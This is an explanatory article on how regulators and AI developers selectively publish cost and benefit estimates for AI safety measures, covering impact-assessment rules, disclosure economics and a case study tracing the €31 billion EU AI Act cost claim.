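# Selective disclosure of cost and benefit estimates for AI safety measures

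## What these estimates are and how disclosure becomes selective

An AI safety measure is a step meant to reduce harm from an AI system. The law may require it, as with an outside audit or a risk assessment, or a developer may adopt it voluntarily, as with a filter on dangerous requests, a round of testing or a delayed release. These measures take money and time, and they should prevent losses. When governments propose rules, they publish estimates of these costs and benefits in an impact assessment, which US federal agencies call a regulatory impact analysis. Developers occasionally publish figures for their own safeguards.

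Selective disclosure means publishing estimates that favour a chosen position while leaving out or playing down known estimates that count against it. Ordinary fact-checking tends to miss the practice because every number in the document may be accurate. Both supporters and opponents of a rule can do it.

### The vocabulary of an estimate

Suppose a government proposes a rule requiring 20 AI developers to buy an outside audit every year. An analyst starts from a baseline, which is a forecast of what would happen without the rule. If eight of the 20 would buy the audit anyway, the rule causes 12 audits a year, and the analyst should count only those. The analyst must use the same baseline for costs and benefits, so if the costs exclude the eight voluntary audits, the benefits must exclude the harm those audits prevent. Because nobody will be able to observe what would have happened without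 the rule, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, advises agencies to acknowledge the uncertainty and, where necessary, use several baselines.

Compliance cost is what a regulated firm spends to meet a rule. For an audit requirement, this is the auditor's fee and the hours of the engineers who assist. If the audit delays a product's release by a month, the loss from the delay is a wider cost. The compliance figure excludes that loss, even when it is larger than the compliance cost.

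A transfer, such as a fine that a developer pays into the state treasury, moves money from one party to another without using up resources. Transfers of any size cancel out when net benefit is calculated, though they matter a good deal to the payer and recipient. Net benefit is therefore a poor guide to rules whose purpose is to move money. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, relays an argument by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center that such rules should be exempt from the White House's cost-benefit process.

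A monetised benefit is a benefit with a money value: if the audits prevent data breaches that would have cost users $30 million, that is the sum. Fewer cases of discrimination may be just as real and carry no price, and readers often take the blank for a zero. (Break-even analysis, which works out how large the unpriced benefit would have to be for the measure to pay, is one partial repair.)

Discounting converts future sums into today's money, on the view that a dollar later is worth less than a dollar now. Preventing a loss of $100 million twenty years away is worth about $67 million today at a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, $55 million at 3 per cent and $26 million at 7 per cent. Net benefit is benefits minus costs, both in today's money. If preventing that loss costs $50 million now, the net benefit is about +$17 million at 2 per cent, +$5 million at 3 per cent and −$24 million at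 7 per cent, with only the discount rate changed.

### Who must publish an estimate

In the United States, the general duty to analyze costs and benefits comes from presidential orders. President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 first required benefit-cost analysis of the most important regulations (Shrader and Mechanik, 2026), and President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 kept the requirement in modified form. The White House's *EO 12866* directs agencies to assess all costs and benefits of the available alternatives. Agencies must do a full analysis when a rule's effect on the economy reaches $100 million in any one year. The Department of Transportation's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* explains that benefits, costs or transfers of that size are each enough on their own. A rule that only transfers money can therefore require a full analysis, even though the transfers cancel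 out in it. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews the analyses.

The budget office's Circular A-4 tells agencies how to estimate costs and benefits, and the version in force dates from September 2003. The Biden administration finished a revision in November 2023 that lowered the discount rate to 2 per cent, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, in section 6(b) of the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), also known as Executive Order 14192. The 2003 version requires results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 per cent, as OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* confirms. A federal estimate from 2024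 may therefore differ from one from 2026 only because the rate changed. Estimates made with agency software may differ for the same reason. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) changed the rate that staff are to use and removed a link to the 2023 guidance.

Order 14192 also set up a second account that records only costs. Agencies must name ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and for fiscal year 2025 the total incremental cost of new rules had to be "significantly less than zero". A rule that costs $40 million and prevents $120 million of harm is recorded in this account as a $40 million cost. In *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Shapiro criticizes the two-for-one order of Trump's first term on the same grounds, arguing that it essentially discarded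 the benefit-cost framework.

Agencies now face less pressure to publish a full analysis when they repeal a rule. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an OIRA memorandum of October 2025 cut the presumptive review period for most deregulatory actions to 28 days and encouraged agencies to consult OIRA on when they need a cost-benefit analysis. The economists Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) write in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* that the administration has directed agencies to decide which rules to repeal by whether a statute requires them, "without regard to the benefit–cost effects".

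Executive Order 14215 extended OIRA review to agencies such as the Federal Communications Commission, which earlier presidents had left out of the process. Legis1, a legislative news service, called the legal status of this extension uncertain in its summary of a congressional research report. In July 2026, after the Supreme Court ruled that the president may remove the heads of these agencies at will, The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* reported that the agencies must now coordinate their rules with OIRA. They include the Federal Trade Commission, which would likely write any federal consumer rule on AI.

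These orders do not bind Congress, which can pass an AI statute without an analysis under Order 12866. Citizens also cannot use the orders to force the disclosure of a missing estimate, because Order 14192, like Order 12866 of 1993, expressly creates no right enforceable in court against the government.

California requires a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment (SRIA) when an agency expects the economic impact of a regulation to exceed $50 million in a 12-month period. The agency must state its baseline, all costs and benefits, the alternatives it considered, and why it rejected each. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary*, written for rules that cover risk assessments and automated decision-making, discloses a gap in its estimates. The agency estimated the dollar value of reduced cybercrime, but stated that it could not find information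 to quantify the benefits to consumers reliably and described those benefits in words. As in Washington, the requirement applies to regulations, so a bill in the California legislature does not need an SRIA.

The European Commission prepares an impact assessment for proposals that are likely to have significant economic, social or environmental effects. Its Better Regulation Guidelines, rewritten in 2021, prescribe the method. A Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the draft, and the Commission publishes the Board's opinion along with the assessment. The Commission largely sets these rules itself, and it can skip the assessment when it judges a matter urgent. Parliament and the member states later amend the proposal, usually without a new assessment, so the published figures may describe a different law from the one that passed. For example, the assessment for the EU's AI Act dates from 2021,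 before legislators added the duties on general-purpose models.

In the United Kingdom, departments assess their own proposals, and the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body, gives an opinion on the larger ones. The government's 2023 framework set the threshold for review at a net direct cost or saving to business of £10 million a year. That measure excludes benefits to the public, which the assessment reports separately, under net social value. Someone who quotes only the business figure therefore omits most of the case for the rule, even though the figure is official.

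### What developers must publish

Developers face much lighter duties. Their safeguards require ordinary spending and also impose what engineers call safety overhead, or the alignment tax, which includes extra computing, delay, wrongly refused requests and lost capability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for new models, a report summarising their risk assessments, but not what the safeguards cost. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computing and energy used in training and show regulators on request, but it does not require a separate figure for safety. Ordinary company accounts report research spending as a total.

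The June 2026 federal order on advanced AI adds no duty either. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes a voluntary framework for giving the government access to frontier models, with classified tests of their cyber capabilities and an explicit bar on mandatory licensing. Government testers may learn much about safeguards this way, but the public may not, because a clause quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* puts all the testing under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms.

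A regulator estimating the cost of a safety measure often depends on firms that have no duty to publish the figure. When a developer does release a number, it has usually chosen which costs to count and for which product. A missing number proves very little, because the law allows firms to stay silent and most would do so anyway.

### Four forms of selection

Take the 20 developers again, and suppose this time that all 20 audits are new. An audit costs $2 million if the auditor can work from existing documents and $4.5 million if engineers must build a test environment, so the annual cost is $40 million or $90 million. AI incidents cause $300 million of losses a year. One competent study finds that audits prevent a tenth of such losses, and another, equally competent, finds four tenths, which gives a benefit of $30 million or $120 million. The possible net results, in millions of dollars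 a year, are these:

| | Benefits of 30 | Benefits of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of 40 | −10 | +80 |
| Costs of 90 | −60 | +30 |

An opponent can announce a loss of $60 million and a supporter a gain of $80 million without either of them giving a false number. The $140 million gap comes entirely from which row and column each one chooses. If the two cost figures are equally likely, and the two benefit figures are too, the expected result is a gain of $10 million.

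The simplest way to produce one of the outer cells is to withhold an estimate. The agency commissions and receives both studies of the benefits but publishes only one. Readers cannot correct for the omission because they do not know the other study exists. The standard American example is the tip-pooling rule that the Labor Department proposed in 2017 without including its staff's estimate of the tips workers stood to lose.

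Leaving out a whole category of costs or benefits is different from withholding an estimate, because the category may never have been estimated. The opponent of a measure counts the cost of delayed products but not the value of fewer incidents, and the supporter does the reverse. Anyone who looks for the missing category can often see that it was left out. The American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026), from a centre-right think tank, describes a Department of Homeland Security rule on immigrants' use of public benefits. The department priced little beyond the time that organisations would spend reading the rule, and discussed the other costs only in words. The Forum expected those costs to be substantial, given how much money the rule would move. Someone who sees only the dollar total would miss the full analysis's warning about them.

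The table shows the form of selective disclosure in which a publisher chooses among estimates. Several defensible figures are available, perhaps all of them public, and the publisher uses one without showing what results the others would give. Discount rates make this easy. An agency that follows the 2003 circular reports results at both 3 and 7 per cent, and if one shows a net benefit and the other a net cost, a press office can quote whichever it prefers.

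A true figure can also mislead through its presentation. The opponent might multiply $90 million by ten years and compare the $900 million total with a benefit of $30 million "a year". Or a headline might give the cost as "up to $90 million" without mentioning the lower figure. Labels can also mislead. The Trump administration projected $1.5 trillion in savings from the rules it planned to end by September 2026, The Spokesman-Review reported, and liberal groups objected that the analysis did not fully count the benefits those rules had provided. Calculating savings in regulatory costs is legitimate, but the word "savings" makes it easy for newspaper readers to mistake the figure for the net gain to the country.

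### Telling selection from error and from uncertainty

Innocent conduct can look like any of the four forms. The main difference is what the publisher knew. Selective disclosure requires that the publisher knew of an estimate that counted against its position and left it out or played it down. A lopsided result alone does not establish this.

Error is a mistake that the publisher has not noticed. For example, an analyst might type 200 developers instead of 20 and report an audit cost of $400 million instead of $40 million, which happens to help the rule's opponents. Mistakes in the same document that hurt the publisher's own side suggest error, as does a prompt correction. Someone who keeps quoting $400 million after seeing the arithmetic can no longer claim that the figure is an error.

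Real uncertainty means that nobody has a reliable figure or that good methods disagree. The publisher should then say so, give the range, and apply the same standard to costs and benefits. The *Consumer's Guide to Regulatory Impact Analysis* includes this symmetrical treatment among its ten checks. If an agency drops a benefit because the evidence is weak but keeps a cost based on equally weak evidence, uncertainty does not explain the difference. The cause may still be habit, because there are usually invoices for costs but seldom for benefits.

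Proof of selective disclosure mostly has to come from records, such as a draft that contains the missing figure, a dated spreadsheet, an instruction to remove a table, or a different number that the same company gave its investors. Without such records, a change of method can be evidence of selection if it came after the results were known. The weight of a missing figure as evidence also depends on how common innocent gaps are. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration* (2025) finds substantial noncompliance with Circular A-4 in the reports that the budget office has sent Congress since 1997, under presidents of both parties. Because so many agencies leave out required figures on so many subjects, one more missing figure in an AI rule is weak evidence of a motive.

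A dispute at the EPA shows how much these checks can settle. In January 2026 the agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of certain air-pollution limits. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), it said its old method had conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted, and it promised to keep quantifying emissions reductions while it looked for alternatives. Critics accused it of valuing life at zero dollars. The EPA had published such values for years, so it was able to produce them, and it disclosed the change in the text of the rule. To check for symmetry, a reader would still have to find out whether the agency also dropped cost estimates of similar quality.

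The opposite charge has a longer history. The Mercatus Center's *Inflated Benefits in Agencies' Economic Analysis* argues that most of the benefits the EPA estimated for certain rules on fine particles came from a change in how it calculated risk below the levels at which studies had measured harm, and that this change had little scientific support. If that is right, the agency chose among estimates, but it may not have chosen this one because of the size of the benefits. To judge that, a reader would need to know what information the EPA's analysts had when they changed the method.

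## Why regulators and developers publish some estimates and hold back others

Economists have studied a simple version of this problem since the early 1980s. One party can prove a fact that another wants to know, but no law requires it to do so. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box can hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller may label the box or leave it blank, but may not lie. Buyers should conclude that a blank box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". For the same reason, a label of "at least six" must mean exactly six. Buyers assume the worst quality that fits the label, so the seller does best to disclose everything. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found the same pattern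 with a salesperson, whose buyers expect that any withheld information is unfavourable to the product. Economists call this process unravelling.

Selective disclosure matters for AI rules because people can't always assume that a missing estimate is a damaging one. Grossman's unravelling result, in which buyers assume the worst about anything a seller withholds, requires disclosure to be free and easy to verify, and buyers to know that the seller has the information. Outsiders often don't know whether a regulator or developer has a cost estimate. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts that would move their share price without helping a competitor. One answer is that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding a bad forecast from one who never made a forecast.

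### A worked example

Suppose a developer opposes a mandate and wants legislators to think compliance would be expensive. Its cost estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $100 million. The developer can publish the estimate or stay silent, but cannot fake it. If it stays silent, legislators assume the cost is the average of the estimates a developer would withhold.

In the first case, everyone knows the developer has an estimate. If only developers with costs above 80 published, silence would imply a cost between 0 and 80, or 40 on average. A developer with an estimate of 60 would then prefer to publish, as would every other developer with an estimate above 40. Once they all publish, silence implies a cost of 20 on average, so developers with estimates above 20 publish too. This continues until silence implies a cost of zero.

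Now suppose there is an even chance that the developer has no estimate, and that it cannot prove this. A developer without an estimate has an expected cost of 50, which makes silence look much less bad. The developer publishes only above some cutoff T, where publishing and silence leave legislators with the same belief. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the general formula, which comes from Dye and from Jung and Kwon (1988). With these numbers it becomes:

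T = (½ × 50 + ½ × T/100 × T/2) ÷ (½ + ½ × T/100)

This simplifies to T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, so T is about 41.4. About 71 per cent of silent developers have no estimate and an expected cost of 50, while the other 29 per cent are hiding estimates that average 20.7. The weighted average is 41.4, which matches T.

The cutoff depends on how common it is to have no estimate:

| Chance of having no estimate | Developer publishes only above | Average published figure |
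|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 |
| 10% | 24.0 | 62.0 |
| 50% | 41.4 | 70.7 |
| 90% | 48.7 | 74.3 |

The true average is 50 in every row. Someone who averages the published figures in the third row will overstate the cost by about 40 per cent, even though each figure is honestly reported. A supporter of the mandate who wants costs to look low would do the reverse and publish only estimates below 58.6, which average 29.3. The table also shows that the more developers there are with no estimate at all, the safer it is for the others to withhold theirs.

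### Whether audiences discount silence enough

The legislators in this example reason perfectly. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether real people do. In its laboratory game, a sender privately saw a number and could either show it truthfully or stay silent, and a receiver then guessed the number. Senders did better when the guess was high, so they disclosed high numbers and withheld low ones. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be trusting, and these expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. Legislators rarely get such feedback, because a mandate passes or fails once and years may go by before anyone measures its cost.

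A sender with several estimates can also show only the best one. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, gave senders N pieces of true but noisy evidence and let them show at most K. The experiment had six versions, with K set at 1 or 3 and N equal to K, 10 or 50. When N equalled K, senders could show all their evidence, but they often concealed some or all of it. When N was larger, they mostly stopped concealing and showed their most favourable pieces. Receivers grew more sceptical as N rose, but not sceptical enough. Their errors were similar in size under concealment and selection, but selection caused more distortion overall because senders used it far more often.

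Large developers and agencies can usually produce many estimates of the same cost by changing the assumptions. If a developer draws ten honest estimates at random between 0 and 100 and publishes the highest, the published figure will average about 91. With 50 estimates, it will average about 98. The receivers in the experiment knew how many pieces of evidence the sender had. Readers of a consultant's report are probably in a worse position, because they usually don't know how many versions of the model the consultant ran. Farina and colleagues also conclude that forcing senders to disclose a fixed number of items does little when they have many to choose from. A law requiring each developer to publish one cost estimate would have this weakness.

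Farina and colleagues found that when the truth was unfavourable, a minority of senders consistently refrained from showing flattering evidence that would have misled the receiver. So a convenient estimate may not have been selectively disclosed.

Publishers can also be vague, for example by saying that costs "could reach" some figure. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) found in *Spin Doctors* that senders profited from using vague messages to fool less sophisticated receivers. Requiring precise statements made messages easier to interpret, but fewer senders then disclosed anything, and silence misled the same receivers.

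Figures published by others also affect disclosure. *When Public Signals Backfire*, a 2026 working paper, reports an experiment in which receivers saw a public signal related to the sender's private information. Senders disclosed less when the signal was more favourable to them, and receivers could end up knowing less than without it. If a trade association has already announced a high cost for an AI mandate, a developer with a lower estimate can withhold it and leave the association's figure unchallenged.

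### Pressures on regulators

Agencies often have to publish something, so they are less able than developers to withhold estimates entirely. But they still choose which assumptions to make, which alternatives to consider, and which effects to quantify.

Economists may start their analysis after the rule has already been chosen, because a president promised it or Congress ordered it by a deadline. They then have little reason to look for a better alternative. Cecot and Hahn (2020) discuss federal analyses that had no influence on the rule, including some that agencies produced only after the rule was final. Superiors may also press economists to change their analysis, as in the dispute over the Labor Department's tip-pooling analysis.

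Central review gives agencies a second reason to shape the numbers, because they need OIRA's approval. Outright failure is rare. Dudley (2022) puts withdrawals at about 6 per cent of the rules under review, and returns by OIRA at less than 1 per cent. Staff settle most disagreements between themselves, and someone who reads only the final analysis cannot see which numbers changed along the way. An agency can also try to avoid the heavier requirements. A rule with an estimated effect of $98 million a year escapes the full federal analysis that a $102 million rule needs, so an agency short of time or economists gains by landing just under the line. (Statisticians can test for bunching at such thresholds.)

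Court rulings can also affect which estimates regulators publish. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court struck down a rule on shareholder voting, partly because it found that the Securities and Exchange Commission had "inconsistently and opportunistically framed the costs and benefits". The court also faulted the commission for failing to quantify certain costs or explain why it could not. Agency lawyers could respond to the ruling by measuring and explaining more, or by cutting any uncertain estimate that an opponent could quote in court, which would leave the public with a tidier but less informative document. Judges usually accept an agency's choice of method if it gives a reason, but the agency doesn't know in advance which judges will hear the case.

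Many agencies hire consultants to estimate costs and benefits. For example, the research institute CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone carried out the study that supported the European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act. Consultants bring expertise that an agency may lack, but they also hope for the next contract, and the client decides which questions the contract covers. An industry group that commissions a study has the same power, and it may have no duty to publish a result it dislikes. These are reasons to look for the contract and ask whether the client saw drafts, but they are not evidence that a particular consultant changed a number to please the client.

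### Regulatory budgets

A regulatory budget limits the costs that an agency may impose through new rules. Executive Order 14192, with its ten-for-one requirement, created one for federal agencies. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Trump Administration Institutes “10-to-1” Deregulation Rule*, the White House budget office (OMB) is to tell each agency the total incremental cost it may add after fiscal year 2025. The order's text in the Federal Register (2025) links these limits to annual cost submissions that begin with fiscal year 2026. OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, issued on 26 March 2025, covers fiscal year 2025 onward.

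Estimates put the cost of the audit rule from the previous section at either $40 million or $90 million a year, and its benefits at either $30 million or $120 million. An agency that wants to adopt the rule under a budget gains by choosing the $40 million estimate, because it then needs fewer offsetting savings. If it later repeals the rule, it gains by choosing $90 million, because it can record a larger saving. Neither result depends on the benefit figure, so the budget gives the agency no reason to pay for a good benefits study.

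Readers can check the saving an agency claims from repealing a rule by comparing it with the cost the agency estimated when it adopted the rule, using the same years and discount rate. The saving should normally be smaller, because firms can't recover the start-up costs they have already paid. A larger saving needs an explanation, such as growth in the number of firms the rule covers.

The published results are hard to interpret. OIRA's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192* claims $211.8 billion in savings on present and future regulatory costs. It counts 646 deregulatory actions against five significant regulatory ones, a ratio of 129 to 1. Only 218 of the 646 changed the Code of Federal Regulations, and OIRA also reports the ratio for these, 43 to 1. The larger ratio compares different units, with changes to rules, guidance and policies of many kinds on one side and significant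 regulatory actions on the other.

The American Action Forum calls the 129 to 1 ratio hard to accept at face value, and hard to check because OIRA counted items that never appeared in the Federal Register. The Forum's own total for 2025 was $129.7 billion, though it thinks differences in the period and agencies covered can probably explain the gap with OIRA's total. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) asks whether the savings come from real deregulation or from housekeeping. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* counted only significant rules for the first half of 2026 and found 59 deregulatory and 28 regulatory actions, or roughly two to one. This count does not refute OIRA's because the periods differ, but it suggests how much the ratio depends on which actions are counted.

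The administration still professes the budget's ten-for-one target, but it has become harder to hold the administration to it. The president repeated the commitment in April 2026. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025* said that OIRA would release the fiscal 2026 cost allowances later. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan* observes that recent White House announcements celebrate individual repeals and broad savings claims instead of demonstrating compliance with the target. The American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* reports that the administration's regulatory agenda projects $1.5 trillion in savings for fiscal 2026. That is about seven times the total OIRA claimed for 2025.

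### Pressures on developers

Developers seldom have to publish cost figures, and a detailed account of what a safeguard costs may show competitors how they run their models. Economists treat this harm as a cost of disclosure, and it is enough to stop unravelling even when everyone knows that the estimate exists. In the earlier example, the developer's estimate lies between 0 and 100. If publishing does it harm equivalent to 10, it will publish only estimates above 20, and legislators will take silence to mean an estimate of 10. If the harm were 50 or more, it would never publish.

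Smith suggests that disclosure costs better explain silence when managers clearly have the information, and that Dye's explanation fits better when outsiders can't tell whether they have it. Both cases arise with AI safeguards. Developers meter their computing, so a company that runs a filter on every request can probably work out how much computing the filter uses. If it doesn't publish the figure, ignorance is an unlikely reason, though trade secrecy or lack of interest could still explain the silence. The revenue lost when a safety test delays a release is much harder to estimate, and the company may never have tried.

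The decision to publish also depends on who else would benefit from the news. Smith distinguishes news about one firm from news about the whole market. A developer may want to announce that it has found an unusually cheap way to run safeguards, since this impresses investors and discourages rivals. But if it learns that customers will pay more for a safer model, it may keep quiet because its competitors could act on the same information. Competition can also change the safety commitments themselves, as it did when Anthropic made its pledge to pause development depend partly on its lead over competitors.

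California's frontier AI law lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, provided they describe and justify the redaction. It is still difficult for outsiders to tell whether a redacted estimate is a legitimate trade secret or a number the developer finds embarrassing.

Investors are another audience, and a planned share offering makes them more important. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for an offering, and the Financial Times reported that December that Anthropic had hired lawyers for one. A company selling shares to the American public can be liable for material misstatements and omissions in its registration documents, which encourages it to list regulation among its risks. It also wants investors to believe that it can comply with new laws and keep growing, though it may want a legislature to believe that compliance would be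 ruinous. Comparing what it tells the two audiences is therefore one of the better checks on its claims, provided that both statements cover the same law and costs.

Lobbying increases the demand for simple numbers. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has campaigned against a patchwork of state AI laws and said it raised $125 million in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. An estimate such as "between $40 million and $90 million, depending on the documents" is too long for an advertisement, so groups on either side have reason to pick one end of the range. Their spending shows how much they care about the outcome but isn't evidence that they hold a contrary estimate.

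Wanting a reputation for safety can lead a developer to disclose its estimates. If it sells to banks or hospitals, it gains by showing that its safeguards work and don't slow the product down. It may even publish unflattering results to look candid. Smith notes that managers in general disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain, and gives reputation and fear of litigation as possible reasons. But such a developer still prefers to report a low safety overhead. It could publish that figure for customers while its lobbyists stress the high cost of a mandate, and both claims could be accurate if the mandate requires more than the developer already does.

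### Discipline or advocacy

People disagree about whether requiring a cost-benefit analysis does any good. *Controlling Agencies with Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Eric Posner, 2001) defends the requirement as a way for elected officials to control agencies. An agency knows more about its rule than the president does, and can use that advantage to pursue its own goals. If it must set out costs and benefits by a standard method, the president can see more of what it is doing. The argument works even if the president cares little about economic efficiency, because a president needs information to pursue any goal.

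Wendy Wagner (2009) takes the opposite view in *The CAIR RIA: Advocacy Dressed Up as Policy Analysis*. She examined the EPA's analysis of the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which limited power-plant pollution that drifts across state lines, and argued that the analysis defended a choice the agency had already made. On this view, requiring agencies to analyze their rules gives them a reason to write persuasively and omit whatever would weaken their case.

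Posner's mechanism works only if the people who receive the analysis can tell when it is slanted. A president or an OIRA economist has to notice that an alternative is missing and ask for it. If nobody does, the agency gets the authority of an official number without that check. A slanted analysis may still be better than none, because it commits the agency to assumptions that an opponent can test.

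Several groups of researchers have scored federal analyses against checklists. *Assessing Regulatory Impact Analyses* (Hahn et al., 2000) reviewed 48 major health, safety and environmental rules from mid-1996 to mid-1999. Agencies quantified net benefits for only 29 per cent of the rules, and the costs and benefits of alternatives for 31 per cent. They discussed no alternatives for 27 per cent. Hahn and Dudley (2007) looked at 74 EPA analyses from the Reagan, first Bush and Clinton administrations, and found that more than 70 per cent gave no quantitative information on net benefits. These results count against Posner's mechanism, since an overseer can't learn much from figures the agency never supplied. Hahn and Tetlock (2008) surveyed the wider evidence and concluded that economic analysis had not had much impact on regulatory decisions.

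Ellig, McLaughlin and Morrall (2013) studied agencies' analyses of economically significant rules proposed from 2008 to 2010, under George W. Bush and then Obama. They used scores from a Mercatus Center project that rated each analysis from 0 to 5 on twelve criteria. Quality was generally low but varied widely. More conservative agencies tended to produce better analyses under Obama, and more liberal agencies under Bush. Ellig and colleagues suggest that agencies close to a president's priorities can get their rules through with weaker analysis. That fits Wagner's account better than Posner's, though the pattern could also mean that a new administration rushes the rules it cares about most.

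A checklist can show that an analysis has no estimate of net benefits, but not whether the agency had one and removed it. An analysis can also score well with wrong numbers if it explains them clearly. The scores are therefore better evidence of how common gaps are than of why they occur. Most analyses in the EPA sample had no net-benefit figure.

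## Tracing a claimed cost of an AI law to its source

Most people meet a cost estimate in a headline or a speech, several steps away from the document where it began. By then it may have lost the assumptions that made it true. A reader can usually recover them in five steps:

1. Find the first document that contains the figure. It may not be the one that later writers name.
2. If the figure rests on a percentage, find out what it is a percentage of.
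3. Check which firms and products the estimate covers, and compare them with the text of the law.
4. Check whether the estimate subtracts work that those firms already do.
5. Follow the figure forward through press releases, news reports and speeches, and note where the wording changes.

In July 2021, three months after the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act, Mueller claimed in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent. Mueller was an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-industry think tank in Washington.

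### The study behind the figure

Mueller attributed his numbers to the Commission's impact assessment. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), the page numbers he cited do not exist in that document. They belong to the supporting study by CEPS and two consultancies. Tech Monitor, a technology news site that covered the dispute, credited the same study to the European Investment Bank.

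In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) imagined an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks that five planned requirements would create, such as checking training data and keeping records, and estimated the time each would take. They arrived at about 343 hours, or €10,977 at €32 an hour, then added €12,800 for staff to supervise the system, €5,000 for security testing and €500 for extra data. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17 per cent of the development cost.

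The 17 per cent figure therefore applies to one regulated system whose developer was not already doing any of the required work. It also compares a yearly cost with a development cost that a firm normally pays once.

The 17 per cent estimate may well be too low. Most of the experts at a workshop held by Renda and colleagues thought €32 an hour was less than AI specialists earn. Doubling the wage for the 343 hours alone would raise the estimate to 24 per cent. The researchers also left out the cost of delayed launches and the fees of outside lawyers, which ran from €250 to €1,600 an hour, although firms told them that legal advice would be an important cost.

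To estimate the cost for the whole economy, they divided forecasts of AI investment by €170,000 to get the number of systems, then multiplied that number by €29,277. This amounts to taking 17 per cent of all AI investment. The higher of their two forecasts gives a cost of €11.4 billion for the EU in 2025.

Renda and colleagues then made two deductions. They took 36 per cent off the 2025 cost because many firms already did some of the work, for example to comply with data protection law, and would learn to do the rest more cheaply. This figure assumes that the best-prepared sector would save half its costs and that other sectors would partly catch up. The second deduction was larger, because the Act's main requirements would apply only to high-risk systems, which they assumed were 10 per cent of the total. That left a cost of €726 million for the EU in 2025.

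### How 17 per cent became €31 billion

Suppose that firms invest €100 billion in AI. A compliance cost of 17 per cent comes to €17 billion if the law covers every system, but only €1.7 billion if it covers a tenth of them.

The study's yearly figures for the EU allow the same comparison. This table totals them for 2021 to 2025 under the higher investment forecast, in billions of euros. The study gives yearly costs for 100 and 10 per cent coverage, and the other rows scale those costs in proportion.

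| Share of AI systems covered | Firms do none of the work already | Firms do some of it already |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31.3 | 24.2 |
| 35% | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| 15% | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Mueller's €31 billion matches the top left cell, and CEPS concluded that he had probably calculated it this way. It is the cost if the law covers all AI and firms have done nothing to prepare. It also includes €2.7 billion for 2021, a year before the law's expected start date in the study. None of the high-risk duties applied in any of the five years, and the EU's Digital Omnibus has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

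The broad reading predates Mueller. Renda and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that compliance would cost "roughly 17% of total AI investment cost", and DataGuidance repeated the figure in its headline, *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. But the next sentence of Renda and colleagues' conclusion gives the cost for high-risk systems only, €131 million to €345 million in 2022, which shows how much the scope matters.

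The claim about investment needs an extra assumption about how firms react to higher costs. Suppose a firm has a fixed budget of €117 for AI. If compliance adds 17 per cent, the firm spends €100 on AI and €17 on compliance, so its investment falls by about 15 per cent. For investment to fall by almost 20 per cent, firms would also have to cut their total budgets. Renda and colleagues expected a milder effect, at least on small and medium-sized firms, and wrote that the Act "would not make investments substantially unprofitable".

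Mueller's two headline figures also overlap. Firms pay no compliance costs on projects they abandon, so if investment fell by a fifth, the €31 billion would shrink to about €25 billion.

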